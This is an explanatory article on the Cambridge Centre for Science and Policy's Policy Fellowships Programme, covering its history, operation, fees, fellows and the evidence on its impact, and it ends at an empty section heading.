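# The Policy Fellowships Programme of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy

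## How a Policy Fellowship works

The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) is a small unit of the University of Cambridge that acts as a knowledge broker, connecting civil servants and other policy professionals with researchers. Its main activity is the Policy Fellowships Programme. A Policy Fellow stays in their job for the two years of the fellowship, brings a list of questions from that job to Cambridge, and spends up to five days there in one-to-one meetings with as many as 30 researchers. CSaP's staff find and invite the researchers, and afterwards help the fellow keep up these contacts and make new ones. The programme is called a policy-to-research fellowship because the fellows visit researchers, whereas research-to-policy fellowships place researchers inside government.

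### Origins

Cambridge had already run a similar scheme, the Cambridge University Government Policy Programme. According to CSaP, it held sixteen one-day seminars between 1998 and 2007, at which scientists briefed senior policy professionals, many of whom had little scientific background. In 2008 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the UK government, published a report on how academia and government could work together. The council cited the seminars as good practice and recommended more work like them. CSaP opened in 2009 to meet that need, with donations from the David Harding Foundation and the Isaac Newton Trust. The British Ecological Society, in *CSaP: Bridging the Gap Between Science and Policy* (2012), reported a founding donation of £1.25 million.

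David Cleevely, the founding director, had co-founded several networking organisations for Cambridge businesses. He was clear from the start that the centre would not spend its money on research to tell policy makers what to do, but he took longer to settle on what it should do. Cleevely (2018) recalled in a lecture that he spent 2009 experimenting with events and visitor schemes and went through seven versions of the budget. He traced the fellowship to a conversation on 18 December 2009 with Arnoud de Meyer of the university's Judge Business School, who had hosted a Belgian health minister on a visit to academics and health policy makers. De Meyer had noticed that managers who visited researchers went home with knowledge and contacts they could use in their jobs, whereas researchers who did projects for managers went back to research. Cleevely sketched the programme after the Christmas break.

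The pilot began in May 2010 with two week-long visits. CSaP's *Policy Fellows Programme Launched* (2010) names the visitors as Lucia Costanzo, who headed EU research policy in a unit of the UK business department, and Michael Eaton, who directed a public-sector broadband network for the Welsh Assembly Government. CSaP's *New Policy Fellows Announced* (2011) reports 19 fellows for the whole pilot year. CSaP generally dates the programme's launch proper to 2011, when its first full academic year began.

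### Applying

The core fellowship is for Directors and Deputy Directors in the UK civil service, two senior grades below the very top, and for people of similar standing elsewhere. CSaP has separate schemes for junior staff and for the most senior officials. Applicants send CSaP their reasons for applying, their questions, the dates they could visit, a short biography and a CV. They must also say how they will use what they learn to influence public policy, and name a line manager or budget holder who supports the application and can authorise the fee. A panel of senior academics and policy professionals elects 36 fellows a year, in three rounds.

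The questions matter most, because CSaP's staff use them to choose the researchers. CSaP's *Report on the Policy Fellowships Programme, 2012/13* asked applicants for six to ten questions, and CSaP (2016) asked for three to six. Buckley and Sausman, two Cambridge staff members, wrote in 2017 that the usual number was five or six. More recent CSaP guidance allows up to six. The criteria have hardly changed. Each question should be one that research could in principle answer, even if nobody has done that research yet, and should be broad enough to approach from several standpoints. Fellows from business must ask about public policy and leave out their company's commercial interests.

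Buckley and Sausman give examples of the questions fellows bring. One fellow wanted to know which technologies could transform heat production in the UK at scale, a question for scientists and engineers. Another asked why people do not think privacy is important and what follows from that, which is more a matter for social scientists. A third asked how government can build a robust evidence base quickly enough to respond to new and changing challenges.

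### Finding the researchers

Staff need at least six weeks to arrange a visit. They look for people in any department whose work bears on at least one of the questions, using a database that links fellows to researchers. The database is limited by what the staff know, so they also build contacts across the university and keep track of current research there. Their search extends to other universities, technology and life science companies around Cambridge, local government and civil society organisations.

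CSaP invites 50 to 60 researchers for a typical week of 25 to 30 meetings. The staff expect refusals and rely on them, because a researcher can judge better than any broker whether their work fits a question. Since the staff can count on researchers to decline when the fit is poor, they can occasionally invite someone whose field seems distant from the question. Researchers may recommend a colleague, or ask what a fellow means by a question before deciding.

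This is an efficient way to match people, but the staff and the researcher judge only relevance, not whether the researcher's view is typical of the field or how strong the evidence for it is. It also selects for researchers who are willing to talk to officials. A fellow has to rely on meeting a range of people to recognise an eccentric opinion.

As a broker, CSaP also manages each side's expectations. It tells fellows that every researcher has agreed to discuss at least one of their questions, and that no single meeting needs to cover them all. The schedule as a whole should provide depth on some questions and breadth across the list. CSaP warns researchers that fellows dislike being lobbied, and that complaining to them about research funding is usually pointless because they can do little about it. It also passes on suggested reading to fellows, who find it hard to tell which of a researcher's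 publications are relevant to them. When a meeting is a poor use of time, CSaP usually attributes this to having misunderstood what the fellow wanted.

In 2018, Cleevely said, CSaP did all this with fewer than seven people and a little over £500,000 a year. The staff time a single fellowship takes is harder to establish. CAPE's *Hosting Policy Fellows* (2024), a guide from a group of universities that adapted the Cambridge model, noted that little detail was openly available on the resources such programmes need.

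Researchers who accept learn at first hand what government needs and how evidence competes with other considerations, and their work may affect a decision. They also have a career reason to accept, because UK assessments of university research take account of effects outside academia, and supporting evidence-based policy can count. CSaP allows researchers to mention paid consultancy towards the end of a meeting, but asks them to spend most of the time on the fellow's questions. Not every researcher is interested. Cleevely remembered a professor of neuroscience who turned down one of CSaP's networking events to stay in the office and mark exam scripts.

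### Five days of meetings

The meetings are informal and usually last an hour, and a fellow has about six in a day. CSaP likes to hold them where the researcher works, so that the fellow can see a laboratory or meet students in the common room. Fellows can ask a researcher to keep what they say confidential, or to use it under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they have heard but not identify who said it.

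In the pilot, fellows spent all five days in Cambridge in a single week. By the autumn of 2011 some were splitting them. Rob Sullivan, the chief executive of a government broadband body, arranged three days in October and two in November, while Brendan Dick of BT booked a single week. CSaP found that fellows valued the flexibility and the time to reflect between visits, and two visits became the norm. CSaP's *Policy Fellows* now describes up to five days across two visits in the first year of the fellowship, as does the Government Office for Science's *Directory of exchange schemes from policy to academia*, updated in February 2026. The fellowship lasts two years, but the meetings that CSaP arranges fall mostly in the first, and what happens in the second depends a good deal on the fellow.

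After a visit, the fellow writes a one-page summary and fills in a short digital record. CSaP recommends setting aside one to four hours for this reflection. It counts a visit as a success if the fellow leaves with new ways of thinking about the questions and a better network of people to work with on the answers, so a visit can succeed without the fellow having changed any policy.

### The rest of the two years

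After a meeting, the researcher automatically receives the fellow's contact details, and the two can write to each other directly. To avoid slowing them down, CSaP asks only to be kept informed. If a researcher worries about putting a fellow under pressure, CSaP will also pass on a message, since the fellow can more easily decline through a third party.

Staff hold two support meetings with each fellow, one within the first year and one at the end. Staff can also arrange a sixth day of meetings, in Cambridge or at an affiliated university, to return to the original questions or try new ones. A fellow whose problem needs a group discussion can ask for a policy workshop. Fellows meet each other at working lunches in London, at an annual conference and through a "buddy" system that pairs newcomers with existing fellows. CSaP requires no report or other product at the end. Some fellows come back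 to Cambridge often, while others take what they have learned back to their offices and rarely return.

After the two years, CSaP invites the most active Fellows to become Continuing Fellows, which the University of Cambridge's *CSaP Policy Fellowships* lists as a paid one-year extension. The others join the alumni network. According to CSaP's *Policy Fellowship Alumni*, its members still take part in workshops and sit on CSaP's panels and committees.

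### Fees

In 2013/14 the fee for the full two years was a subsidised £1,000 for UK government departments, £3,000 for charities and similar bodies, €3,200 for EU institutions and £8,000 for companies. CSaP now charges £6,400 plus VAT for a fellow from government, the wider public sector or the third sector, and £12,800 plus VAT for one from business. Before adjusting for inflation, the price has risen more than sixfold for government departments and by 60 per cent for companies. According to guidance from 2024, college accommodation and local travel cost another £500, which fellows can avoid by finding their own rooms.

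Thirty-six fellows at the lower rate would bring in about £230,000 a year. Fees made up a significant proportion of the centre's income, alongside university money for knowledge exchange, according to *Centre for Science and Policy* (Musa and Burgess, 2019), a study that CSaP and the university commissioned.

Employers pay mainly because they regard the fellowship as training. Buckley and Sausman explain that CSaP sets the fee at a level that middle and senior managers can cover from, for example, professional development budgets. The Department for Education's *CSaP Policy Fellowship* (2025), a contract notice that the department filed under education and training services, gives a value of £36,000 before VAT for April 2025 to March 2026, but not the number of places. Employers can also expect some benefit beyond the individual's training, because fellows invite researchers to speak to their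 departments, bring colleagues to workshops, and host Cambridge master's students on placements.

### One fellowship: Elizabeth Surkovic on risk

CSaP elected Elizabeth Surkovic to a Policy Fellowship in 2012/13, when she was a Deputy Director in the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Her subject was risk. She described her fellowship in CSaP's report for that year.

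She took some time to write her questions, and found this useful because it made her test her own thinking. CSaP used the questions to decide whom she should meet. She had been advised not to seek a focused discussion of them, and she gave later fellows the same advice. In the meetings, the questions were a loose starting point, and she credited the open conversation that followed with ideas she would not otherwise have had. She compared the best meetings to Cambridge supervisions, the university's one-to-one tutorials.

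She most enjoyed the less obvious matches. The Department of Geography gave her a lot of time, and the philosopher Huw Price spent hours with her although he was busy setting up a centre for the study of existential risk, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She also learned about "ontological insecurity", the loss of the sense that the world around one is stable, and later applied the idea in her work.

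Back in London, she used her contacts to get briefings from leading academics for herself and colleagues, and used the link with CSaP to organise events on neutral ground. She wrote that new ideas had gone into policy development and that her team was developing some of them in a new area. She named no particular policy, and this is one satisfied fellow's account in a publication that also served to recruit others. It does show that what a fellow takes away can be only loosely related to the questions.

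### The argument for lasting relationships

CSaP builds relationships between officials and researchers, though it could have offered something simpler, such as an enquiry desk or a commissioned report on each question. One reason is timing. Buckley and Sausman argue that officials need answers to broad questions within a policy cycle, while researchers spend long periods on narrow ones. A study that begins when the official asks may well finish after the decision. Cleevely concluded that people cannot know in advance what they will need to find out, so the contacts should already be in place when the need arises.

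Policy questions also cut across disciplines, and an official may not know which fields are relevant, so CSaP sends a fellow to 25 or 30 people. Cleevely used network theory to support this approach. In a small-world network, most people know those in their own group and a few have links outside it. Adding even one random link can sharply cut the number of steps between any two members. On this view, a meeting that seems unlikely to help is useful even if nothing comes of the conversation, because it connects two groups that had no link.

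CSaP holds that researchers and policy professionals have to understand, trust and respect one another before any kind of research can have an impact. Cleevely thought that writing a report and using it to browbeat officials was bound to fail, partly because its authors would miss much of what makes a policy acceptable to the public or possible to carry out. Alexander Churchill, a fellow whom Musa and Burgess interviewed, contrasted Cambridge's more "organic" exchange with the "transactional" schemes of some other universities, which in his view concentrate on solving a specific problem or selling something.

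Much of this is plausible, but most of the steps are claims about how people behave, and they need evidence. The point about timetables supports the fellowship only if the contacts last until someone needs them. Musa and Burgess selected pairs of fellows and researchers whose records suggested that their meeting had led to something. Even in this group, a few people could no longer recall any outcome after several years, and some of the planned activities had never happened. A proper test would count the contacts that fellows still use in the second year and later, and would include fellows who lost touch. Network theory can show that a short path to an expert exists, but not whether a busy official will follow it or whether the expert will reply.

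CSaP asks fellows for broad questions, so the breadth of their questions is weaker evidence than it looks. CSaP's claim about trust is too strong as worded, because officials use statistics and published reviews by people they have never met. A more modest claim, that officials make more use of research when they know and trust the researcher, could well be right. Testing it would require comparing fellows with similar officials who did not take part, because people who apply are probably keen on research already.

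Cleevely gives the example of monthly visits by academics to the Treasury, which CSaP arranged until interest ran out after about eight workshops. He concluded that the officials had come for fresh people and new ways of thinking, and that the novelty had worn off. This is a good reason to give fellows many first meetings, but it also casts some doubt on the idea that the value lies in continuing contact.

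The largest gap in the evidence is whether good relationships lead to better policy. Cleevely pointed to the waiting list and to rejected applicants, who often tried again. This demand is good evidence that officials value the fellowship, but they could value it as much for their careers or for the time to think. He also resisted performance targets because he thought they would build in preconceptions about how policy making works and stifle the programme. But a programme can be evaluated without targets, and the field has too little evaluation. Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver (2025), in *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England*, observed that schemes to connect academics and policy professionals had multiplied while "little evidence is available to guide what works, how, or for whom". CSaP could check Cleevely's own prediction that the share of fellows reporting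 a direct effect on policy would rise over the years, as needs arose that their networks could meet.

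## Who the fellows have been

According to CSaP's published totals, over 100 policy professionals had taken part by the summer of 2013, after two full academic years. In 2012/13 alone, CSaP counted 1,225 connections with 470 researchers and other experts.

The later totals come from CSaP's *Improving the use of evidence and expertise in public policy* (2016), CSaP's *Networks of expertise and evidence for public policy* (2017), the study by Musa and Burgess, and CSaP's *Annual Report 2020-21* (2021). A more recent set comes from *Improving public policy through the more effective use of evidence and expertise*, an undated copy of CSaP's home page on another website. The last figure is from the announcement of Evidence Exchange, a UK-wide network led by CSaP that brings policy professionals to researchers, which Cambridge Network, a local membership organisation, published.

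| Date | Fellows | Researchers and other experts | Meetings | Meetings per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | over 225 | 1,200 | over 6,000 | about 27 |
| 2017 | nearly 300 | over 1,400 | over 7,800 | about 26 |
| September 2019 | 360 | over 1,600 | not given | – |
| 2021 | over 460 | over 1,700 | over 10,900 | about 24 |
| Undated | 670 | 2,600 | 15,000 | about 22 |
| January 2026 | over 700 | not given | not given | – |

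### What the totals include

The total number of fellows has grown faster than the core programme. CSaP reports 70 to 80 current Policy Fellows, which is consistent with an intake of 36 a year. But between September 2019 and January 2026, the total rose from 360 to over 700, or by about 54 a year.

The likeliest explanation is that CSaP also counts members of its other schemes. It did so in 2017, when the total of nearly 300 took in 37 Policy Leaders Fellows and 16 Junior Policy Fellows. By 2021 there were more schemes. CSaP then had 131 active fellows:

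- 75 Policy Fellows who had joined over the previous two academic years
- 21 Continuing Fellows
- 16 Policy Leaders Fellows
- 15 International Policy Fellows, whom it had recruited with three large research projects
- 4 fellows from the CAPE collaboration.

Excluding the Continuing Fellows, whom CSaP had already counted, leaves 110 people, or about 55 a year. CSaP has since hosted a separate group of 17, mostly from Danish ministries and organisations, whom it lists as its *Queen Mary Centre Policy Fellows 2025*.

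A rough calculation supports this explanation. CSaP's rosters name 90 people elected by summer 2013. At 36 a year after that, the core programme would have reached about 535 people by January 2026. The other schemes add roughly 150, nearly 100 of them Policy Leaders Fellows, which brings the total close to 700. A few people have held two fellowships, so the number of individuals may be slightly lower.

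The wording of the totals also varies. The home page says that 670 people have completed the programme, which should exclude current fellows. The 2026 announcement refers to 700 "public and civil servants", which, taken literally, would exclude fellows from business and charities.

Meetings per fellow fell from about 27 to 22, but core fellows may not be meeting fewer people. The average includes Policy Leaders Fellows, who lower it because they come to Cambridge for single days. The pandemic also had an effect. CSaP's chart of meetings for 2020–21 adds up to just under 500, less than half the figure for 2012/13.

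About a quarter of the meetings in that chart were with people outside the university. Despite the centre's name, many of the rest were with social scientists. Among Cambridge's departments, Politics and International Studies had the most meetings, with 39, followed by the business school with 26, computer science with 25 and law with 24.

### Employers and grades

The 2012/13 intake had 38 members, three of them Junior Policy Fellows. By CSaP's count, 28 came from UK government departments and agencies, two from the European Commission, and eight from industry and other organisations. The 28 appear to include two people who worked for opposition politicians. The eight include fellows from the Local Government Association and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, as well as from companies such as BP and Procter & Gamble.

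CSaP's *Policy Fellowships 2024-2025* lists 39 people, including two in a joint entry. The comparison below sorts both intakes by employer in the same way.

| Employer | 2012/13 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| UK government departments, embassies, national public bodies and the NHS | 26 | 34 |
| Opposition politicians | 2 | 0 |
| Local and regional government | 1 | 2 |
| European Commission and international organisations | 3 | 2 |
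| Companies | 5 | 0 |
| Charities and research centres | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 39 |

Central government and its public bodies supplied about two-thirds of the fellows in 2012/13 and nearly nine-tenths in 2024/25. The most striking change is the absence of companies in 2024/25. BT, British Airways, BAE Systems, ScottishPower and GlaxoSmithKline each had a fellow in the 2011/12 intake, and Google, PwC and Thomson Reuters had fellows who joined between 2019 and 2021. In 2020–21, 8 per cent of current Policy Fellows still came from industry and half came from Whitehall.

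Price is not an obvious cause, since companies once paid eight times what UK government departments paid and now pay only twice as much. Two intakes of fewer than 40 people are also too few to establish a trend. But the concern is old. Craig Davies, a fellow from the EBRD, told Musa and Burgess that policy is wider than government and that he had always encouraged the organisers to recruit more widely.

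Politicians and their advisers have taken part too. Four sitting MPs were fellows in 2020–21: the Conservatives Bim Afolami and Laura Trott, and Labour's Jonathan Ashworth and Darren Jones. The 2012/13 intake included two special advisers, the political appointees who advise ministers. CSaP (2023) announced the election of another special adviser, Iain Carter, who was also chief of staff to the health secretary.

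CSaP's *New Policy Fellows for Michaelmas 2024* (2024), *New Policy Fellows for Lent 2025* (2025) and *New Policy Fellows for Easter 2025* (2025) list the posts of the 39 fellows in the 2024/25 intake. Twenty were Directors or Deputy Directors by title. Most of the others led a team or an area of analysis, and some of these may have held an equivalent grade under another title. The most senior was Katie Pettifer, chief executive of the Food Standards Agency. The fellows' responsibilities included hydrogen, general practice, disability benefits, prisons and childcare for the under-fives.

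### Junior and Policy Leaders Fellowships

CSaP started its schemes for junior staff and for the most senior officials in 2012/13. Among civil servants, the Junior Policy Fellowship was for those in the third or fourth year of the Fast Stream, a graduate training scheme. One of the first Junior Policy Fellows was Chris Ganje, a policy adviser at BP whose job was to identify technologies that might disrupt the energy system by 2050. He met more than 25 scholars and discussed low-carbon technologies with one of them, the physicist David MacKay.

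The junior scheme stayed small, with four fellows in 2013 and 16 in all by 2017. CSaP's breakdown of active fellows for 2020–21 has no junior category, although an undated CSaP web page still describes the scheme.

The Policy Leaders Fellowship is for Permanent Secretaries (who run government departments), Directors General (the grade below) and chief executives. According to CSaP's *What is the Policy Leaders Fellowship?*, members join by invitation. CSaP invites them to six days in Cambridge over two years and asks them to attend at least two days a year. They meet once a term for a roundtable and see academics one to one. Lord Wilson, a former Cabinet Secretary, was the first chair, and Sally Davies, a former Chief Medical Officer for England, is the current one.

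The first 14 members met in June 2013. Eight were Directors General, six in Whitehall and two at the European Commission. They included Clare Moriarty, responsible for rail at the Department for Transport, and Sue Owen, responsible for strategy at the Department for Work and Pensions. Four were chief executives, among them Geoff Mulgan of the innovation foundation Nesta and Julia Unwin of the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. The other two were BP's head of technology and David Harding, the founder of Winton Capital Management, whose foundation had helped pay for CSaP.

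By 2017 the active members included five Permanent Secretaries: Leslie Evans of the Scottish Government, Antonia Romeo at International Trade, Philip Rycroft at the Department for Exiting the European Union, Jonathan Slater at Education and Chris Wormald at Health and Social Care. The scheme gives CSaP access to people who have much more authority than its core fellows, though they give it much less time.

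Some Policy Fellows have moved up to become Policy Leaders Fellows. Emily Miles was a Policy Fellow when she directed strategy at the environment department, Defra, and a Policy Leaders Fellow when she ran the Food Standards Agency. Akshay Kaul joined the core programme from the Treasury in 2012/13 and is now a Policy Leaders Fellow at Ofgem, the energy regulator.

### Chief scientific advisers

A chief scientific adviser is responsible for scientific advice in a government department, or across government. They are an obvious audience for CSaP, but CSaP's rosters for 2010 to 2013, 2015 to 2017, 2019 to 2021 and 2024/25 name no full chief scientific adviser among the ordinary Policy Fellows. Several fellows were deputies or worked in an adviser's office:

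- Miles Elsden, from the first intake, was deputy chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport by 2013.
- Emma Hennessey was deputy chief scientific adviser at the Foreign Office when CSaP elected her, between 2015 and 2017.
- Jasdeep Sandhu ran the chief scientific adviser's office at the Department for International Development.
- Jan Marco Müller was assistant to the European Commission's chief scientific adviser.

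Musa and Burgess describe Mark Bale as deputy chief scientific adviser at the Department of Health when he joined, but CSaP's *Easter Term 2014 Policy Fellows Elected* (2014) lists him as Deputy Head of Health Science and Bioethics. He may have held both posts. Iain Williams, another fellow, was deputy scientific adviser at Defra when Musa and Burgess profiled him in 2019, but they do not say what post he held when he was elected.

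CSaP's list of former Policy Leaders Fellows includes at least three people who have been chief scientific advisers: Patrick Vallance, Angela McLean and Lucy Chappell. In 2021 Vallance was the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and McLean was the chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence. McLean has since taken over the government-wide role, which she held when the government published *Professor Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology*. Chappell was chief scientific adviser at the Department of Health and Social Care in July 2025, according to CSaP's *Latest news*. The list does not give the dates of their fellowships or the posts they held on joining, so it does not show whether all three were already advisers.

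Müller took up an advisory post after his fellowship. By 2021 he was science and technology adviser at the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service.

### Questions about data and artificial intelligence

By 2017, fellows had brought more than 2,800 questions to Cambridge. CSaP said that year's themes included artificial intelligence and machine learning, national security, energy policy and climate change, but did not give the number of questions on each.

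The fellows whose interests CSaP has described individually were concerned mostly with data. Richard Harries, a Deputy Director at the Department for Communities and Local Government, asked whether new ways of collecting and analysing data could improve how government deals with numbers, and what government should do about social problems that nobody can measure. CSaP sent him to 30 people, including historians, computer scientists, economists and theologians. Julie Pierce, who was responsible for data and digital work at the Food Standards Agency, brought questions about monitoring the global food system, and these became the agenda for a workshop. Zeynep Engin talked to the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft about how to process data so that policy makers could use it as evidence.

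Other fellows have held posts in AI and data, though their job titles only suggest what they came to ask about. Brittany Smith was a policy analyst at the AI company DeepMind, and Natalia Domagala was head of data ethics at the Cabinet Office. The 2024/25 intake includes Alex Moltzau of the European AI Office and Teresa Soter, head of strategy and policy for the UK's National Data Library.

### After the fellowship

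If the programme's value lies in lasting contacts, it matters where fellows go next. According to CSaP's alumni list, which is not always kept current, seven of the 16 fellows elected before July 2011 were in UK government departments. Four of the seven had changed department since 2013. Lucia Costanzo, one of the pilot's first two visitors, had moved from the business department to Defra. Others from the first intake had gone to HSBC, the University of York and University College London. Fellows presumably take their contacts with them, so the department that paid the fee may lose the benefit even when government as a whole keeps it.

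Three of these 16 were still Continuing Fellows in 2021: Stephen Aldridge, a director of analysis in the department responsible for housing and local government; Adam Heathfield of Pfizer; and Graham Pendlebury, formerly of the Department for Transport. This is good evidence that at least a committed minority kept a lasting tie to CSaP, but not that they acted on what researchers told them. The rosters list names and employers, and the totals count every hour-long meeting equally, whether or not it changed a policy.

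## What fellows and researchers report

Most of the evidence on what the meetings lead to comes from the people who attended them. According to Musa and Burgess, CSaP interviews and surveys fellows after their initial meetings in Cambridge, after one year, and at the end of the two-year fellowship. Its only routine survey of researchers is an email sent on the evening of a meeting. CSaP can therefore learn what fellows did with their contacts, but it hears much less from researchers about what happened after a meeting.

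### CSaP's surveys

CSaP's report for 2012/13 gives results for both groups. The table adds together the favourable answers, for example "good" and "very good".

| Question | Favourable answers |
|---|---|
| Fellows: is the programme good value for money? | 97% |
| Fellows: has it been a good investment of your time? | 97% |
| Fellows: how likely are you to consider Cambridge as a source of science advice? | 97% |
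| Fellows: are you now more likely to seek advice from academics? | 100% |
| Researchers: how useful were the meetings? | 97% |

Those who replied clearly liked the programme. But CSaP did not publish the number of responses, and if about 35 fellows replied, the missing 3 per cent would be one person. CSaP released the report on 5 July 2013 (Centre for Science and Policy, *Policy Fellowships report published*, 2013), so fellows who had joined that academic year answered the survey in the first of their two years. When they said they were more likely to consult academics, they were describing an intention, and CSaP gave no figure for how many acted on it.

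CSaP surveyed fellows again in 2014 and 2015. Its *Annual Report 2017* (2017) gave results for the whole period since the launch. At least 89 per cent of fellows reported each of the following: an improved network, fresh perspectives on their work, and a willingness to recommend the programme. Only 33 per cent reported a direct impact on the policy-making process.

The 33 per cent figure is the most informative. It suggests that fellows distinguished between enjoying the programme and changing policy, which makes their other answers more credible. A third would be a good result for five days of meetings if the impacts were substantial. But CSaP again left out the number of responses, and it did not explain what counted as a direct impact, so some fellows may have included a briefing note that others would have ignored. To test Cleevely's prediction that this share would rise over the years,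 CSaP would have to publish separate figures for fellows who had just started, just finished, or finished several years earlier.

Researchers rate a meeting the same evening, so their ratings cannot reflect anything that happens later. A survey from CAPE, whose fellowships follow the Cambridge model, covers a longer period. McAlary's *Quid pro quo?* reports the answers of 50 academics who had met CAPE's fellows between 2021 and 2023, half of them at Cambridge. Of these, 78 per cent agreed that they had enlarged their networks, but relatively few saw a direct effect on their research, and just over half said that nothing had followed the meeting. Some complained that the fellow had asked all the questions. These results are compatible with CSaP's 97 per cent, since researchers can find a conversation useful even if nothing follows from it.

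### Fellows' testimony

The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) has published many accounts by individual fellows. It chose which ones to publish, and nearly all are favourable, as are the short quotations from fellows and researchers on its website. The accounts are most useful where fellows describe something specific they did.

Richard Harries, who had brought questions about government's use of numbers, later hosted a "Science Day" at the Department for Communities and Local Government. Experts from Cambridge and elsewhere discussed how science and technology could help with policy problems, including fracking, urban design, social care and waste collection. The Smith Institute for Industrial Mathematics also agreed to sponsor an investigation, at a study group in Bristol, of "business rates pooling", in which councils combine their income from a local tax on business property. Harries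 wrote about both in CSaP's 2012/13 report. Both examples show that a fellow's contacts can reach the rest of a department, but he did not mention any policy that changed as a result.

Andrew Lightfoot of the Greater Manchester Combined Authority used CSaP as a model for working with the area's universities. He thought their dealings with local government had been ad hoc and that both sides had missed opportunities to work together. He and the authority's chief economic adviser set out to formalise the relationship, which led to a network of combined authorities and academics. He also learned of research that informed discussions about how to organise public health in Greater Manchester.

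Several fellows connected their fellowships to specific documents. Emily Miles reported that a suggestion at a CSaP workshop, to talk about volunteering in more everyday language, had influenced a Defra think piece. Ewen McKinnon, who worked on wellbeing at the Cabinet Office, wrote that insights from his fellowship had fed into international guidance. Poleo (2015), of the Foreign Office, described follow-on work about risk with Huw Price's centre, which linked closely with the team's support for a report on innovation by Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser. None of them identified a decision that would have been different without the fellowship.

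Other fellows said they had changed how they worked. Colin Wilson, an adviser on crime prevention at the Home Office, reported more contact with academics in his first week than in the previous few years put together (Wilson 2013, *Colin Wilson*). Several people he met told him to see the criminologist Larry Sherman, and CSaP arranged the meeting. Afterwards Wilson began to encourage randomised controlled trials in areas where he had thought them impossible. These trials test a policy by assigning people or places to it at random. Ed Humpherson, who led the regulation of official statistics, became more likely to ask his teams whether they knew the latest thinking on a problem.

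Changes like these could matter more than any single piece of advice, because they can affect work on subjects the fellow never raised in Cambridge. But they are hard to verify from the fellow's word alone. Colleagues could say whether Humpherson asks the question more often, and a count of trials at the Home Office could show whether Wilson's encouragement had any effect.

A few fellows mentioned drawbacks. Wilson found some meetings more useful than others. Deborah Bronnert, a Director General at the Foreign Office, sometimes had to think hard about how to apply the subjects to diplomacy. David Mair, who was responsible for science advice to policy at the European Commission's research service, was surprised that most of the scientists he met preferred to discuss where policy had failed to take account of science. He still got ideas for his team and introduced some of the researchers to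 the Commission's own scientists, which he said led to new collaborations.

### The 2019 interview study

In 2019 Chilombo Musa and Gemma Burgess looked for results that CSaP had not yet recorded. CSaP and the university's Research Strategy Office commissioned the work to find material for the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's assessment of university research, and to learn what kinds of outcome the meetings produced and how to develop the programme. The Cambridge Centre for Housing & Planning Research, the university group that did the study, described the interviews as "geared towards identifying examples of impact". Burgess already had a connection with CSaP, which had thanked her in its 2012/13 report for giving her time.

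CSaP's staff searched all the interview transcripts and surveys from more than eight years for signs that anything had followed a first meeting. They listed about 20 pairs of fellows and researchers. Musa and Burgess contacted people on the list, and ten fellows and eight researchers agreed to an interview. In five cases they interviewed both a fellow and a researcher who had worked together, but for the other relationships they had an account from only one side.

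#### An open agreement for biological materials

Linda Kahl, a scientist and lawyer based in the United States, worked for the BioBricks Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open and ethical engineering of biology. During her fellowship she met Jim Haseloff, a Cambridge professor who applies engineering methods to plants. Both were interested in making it easier to share biological materials. Universities' standard contract for sharing them restricted commercial use and stopped recipients from passing materials on freely.

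Kahl and Haseloff set up a working group, which agreed on the aims of a better contract. They based the new contract on the existing standard because university technology transfer officers already knew it, and consulted the officers' American association so that it would also work in the United States. They published it as the Open Material Transfer Agreement, or OpenMTA, in *Nature Biotechnology*. The agreement allows recipients to pass materials on to others and use them commercially. After a little over a year it had more than 50 signatories, including universities, companies, community laboratories and individuals.

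An outsider could check the agreement, the article and the signatories, but the assessment of what the fellowship contributed is Kahl's own. She said that CSaP enabled her to build the necessary network in weeks instead of a year or two. If she is right, the fellowship saved time on a project that she might well have completed anyway, since she led the agreement's development as part of her job. Musa and Burgess do not say how much material people have shared under the agreement. In 2019 Kahl was still trying to get large research funders to adopt it.

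#### A conference and a journal

Zeynep Engin and Jon Crowcroft first talked about data and policy in 2014. They later founded the Data for Policy conference, which first took place in Cambridge in 2015. By 2019 it had run for five years, at Cambridge and University College London, and was attracting over 300 delegates from as far away as Asia and Latin America. With Stefaan Verhulst, an academic in New York, they were also working with Cambridge University Press on a peer-reviewed journal, *Data & Policy*.

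Musa and Burgess interviewed both founders, so the link between the meeting and the conference doesn't rest on one person's memory. The conference and the journal also exist whatever anyone thinks of the fellowship. But both are places to discuss policy, and the study gives no example of a government acting on something presented there. Musa and Burgess call the first conference a great success because of the papers submitted, which shows that researchers were interested but not that policy makers learned anything from them.

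#### A report for the defence review

Alexander Churchill was deputy head of science and technology strategy at the Ministry of Defence when CSaP elected him a Policy Fellow in 2011/12. He wanted to know how the ministry could maintain its technical expertise as new technologies emerged. In 2012 he met Mike Gregory, an engineering professor whose work on "technology roadmaps" dealt with predicting how technologies would advance and choosing where to spend limited funds.

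Churchill worked with Gregory's team and learned how they made the roadmaps. Under a research contract, he then helped produce a report on the technical skills the UK would need for defence and security up to 2035. According to Musa and Burgess, the report informed the ministry's research strategy and the government's 2015 Strategic Defence and Security Review.

Of the three cases, only this one reaches a major government decision, but the evidence for that link is its weakest part. The contract and the report are specific products, but the study does not identify any passage or spending decision in the review that came from them. It also has no interview with Gregory. Churchill was well placed to know what the ministry used, but he co-produced the report and had an interest in its success. Comparing the report's recommendations with the published review would be a reasonable check, though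 some of the relevant work may be secret.

#### Other relationships

The study describes two more cases. Craig Davies of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development invited the architect Alan Short to speak at a debate for people who decide on the bank's investments in cities. Davies considered the exchange useful for Green Cities, a €100 million investment programme. Mark Bale of the Department of Health worked with the Cambridge lawyers Kathy Liddell and John Liddicoat on patents and genetic tests. Together they developed questions for a survey of 1,000 laboratories. Musa and Burgess say the survey helped inform policy on the 100,000 Genomes Project, a national programme of genetic research.

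Researchers benefited too. Rory Coulter, who studies housing, recruited the civil servant Scott Dennison to his advisory board and spoke to him by phone once a year for three years. Franz Fuerst, a property economist, valued fellows' reactions because he mostly analyses data at a desk and could miss things that practitioners see. The education researcher Anna Vignoles invited a fellow from local government to teach a seminar on how she used data in her work.

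### What the interviews can establish

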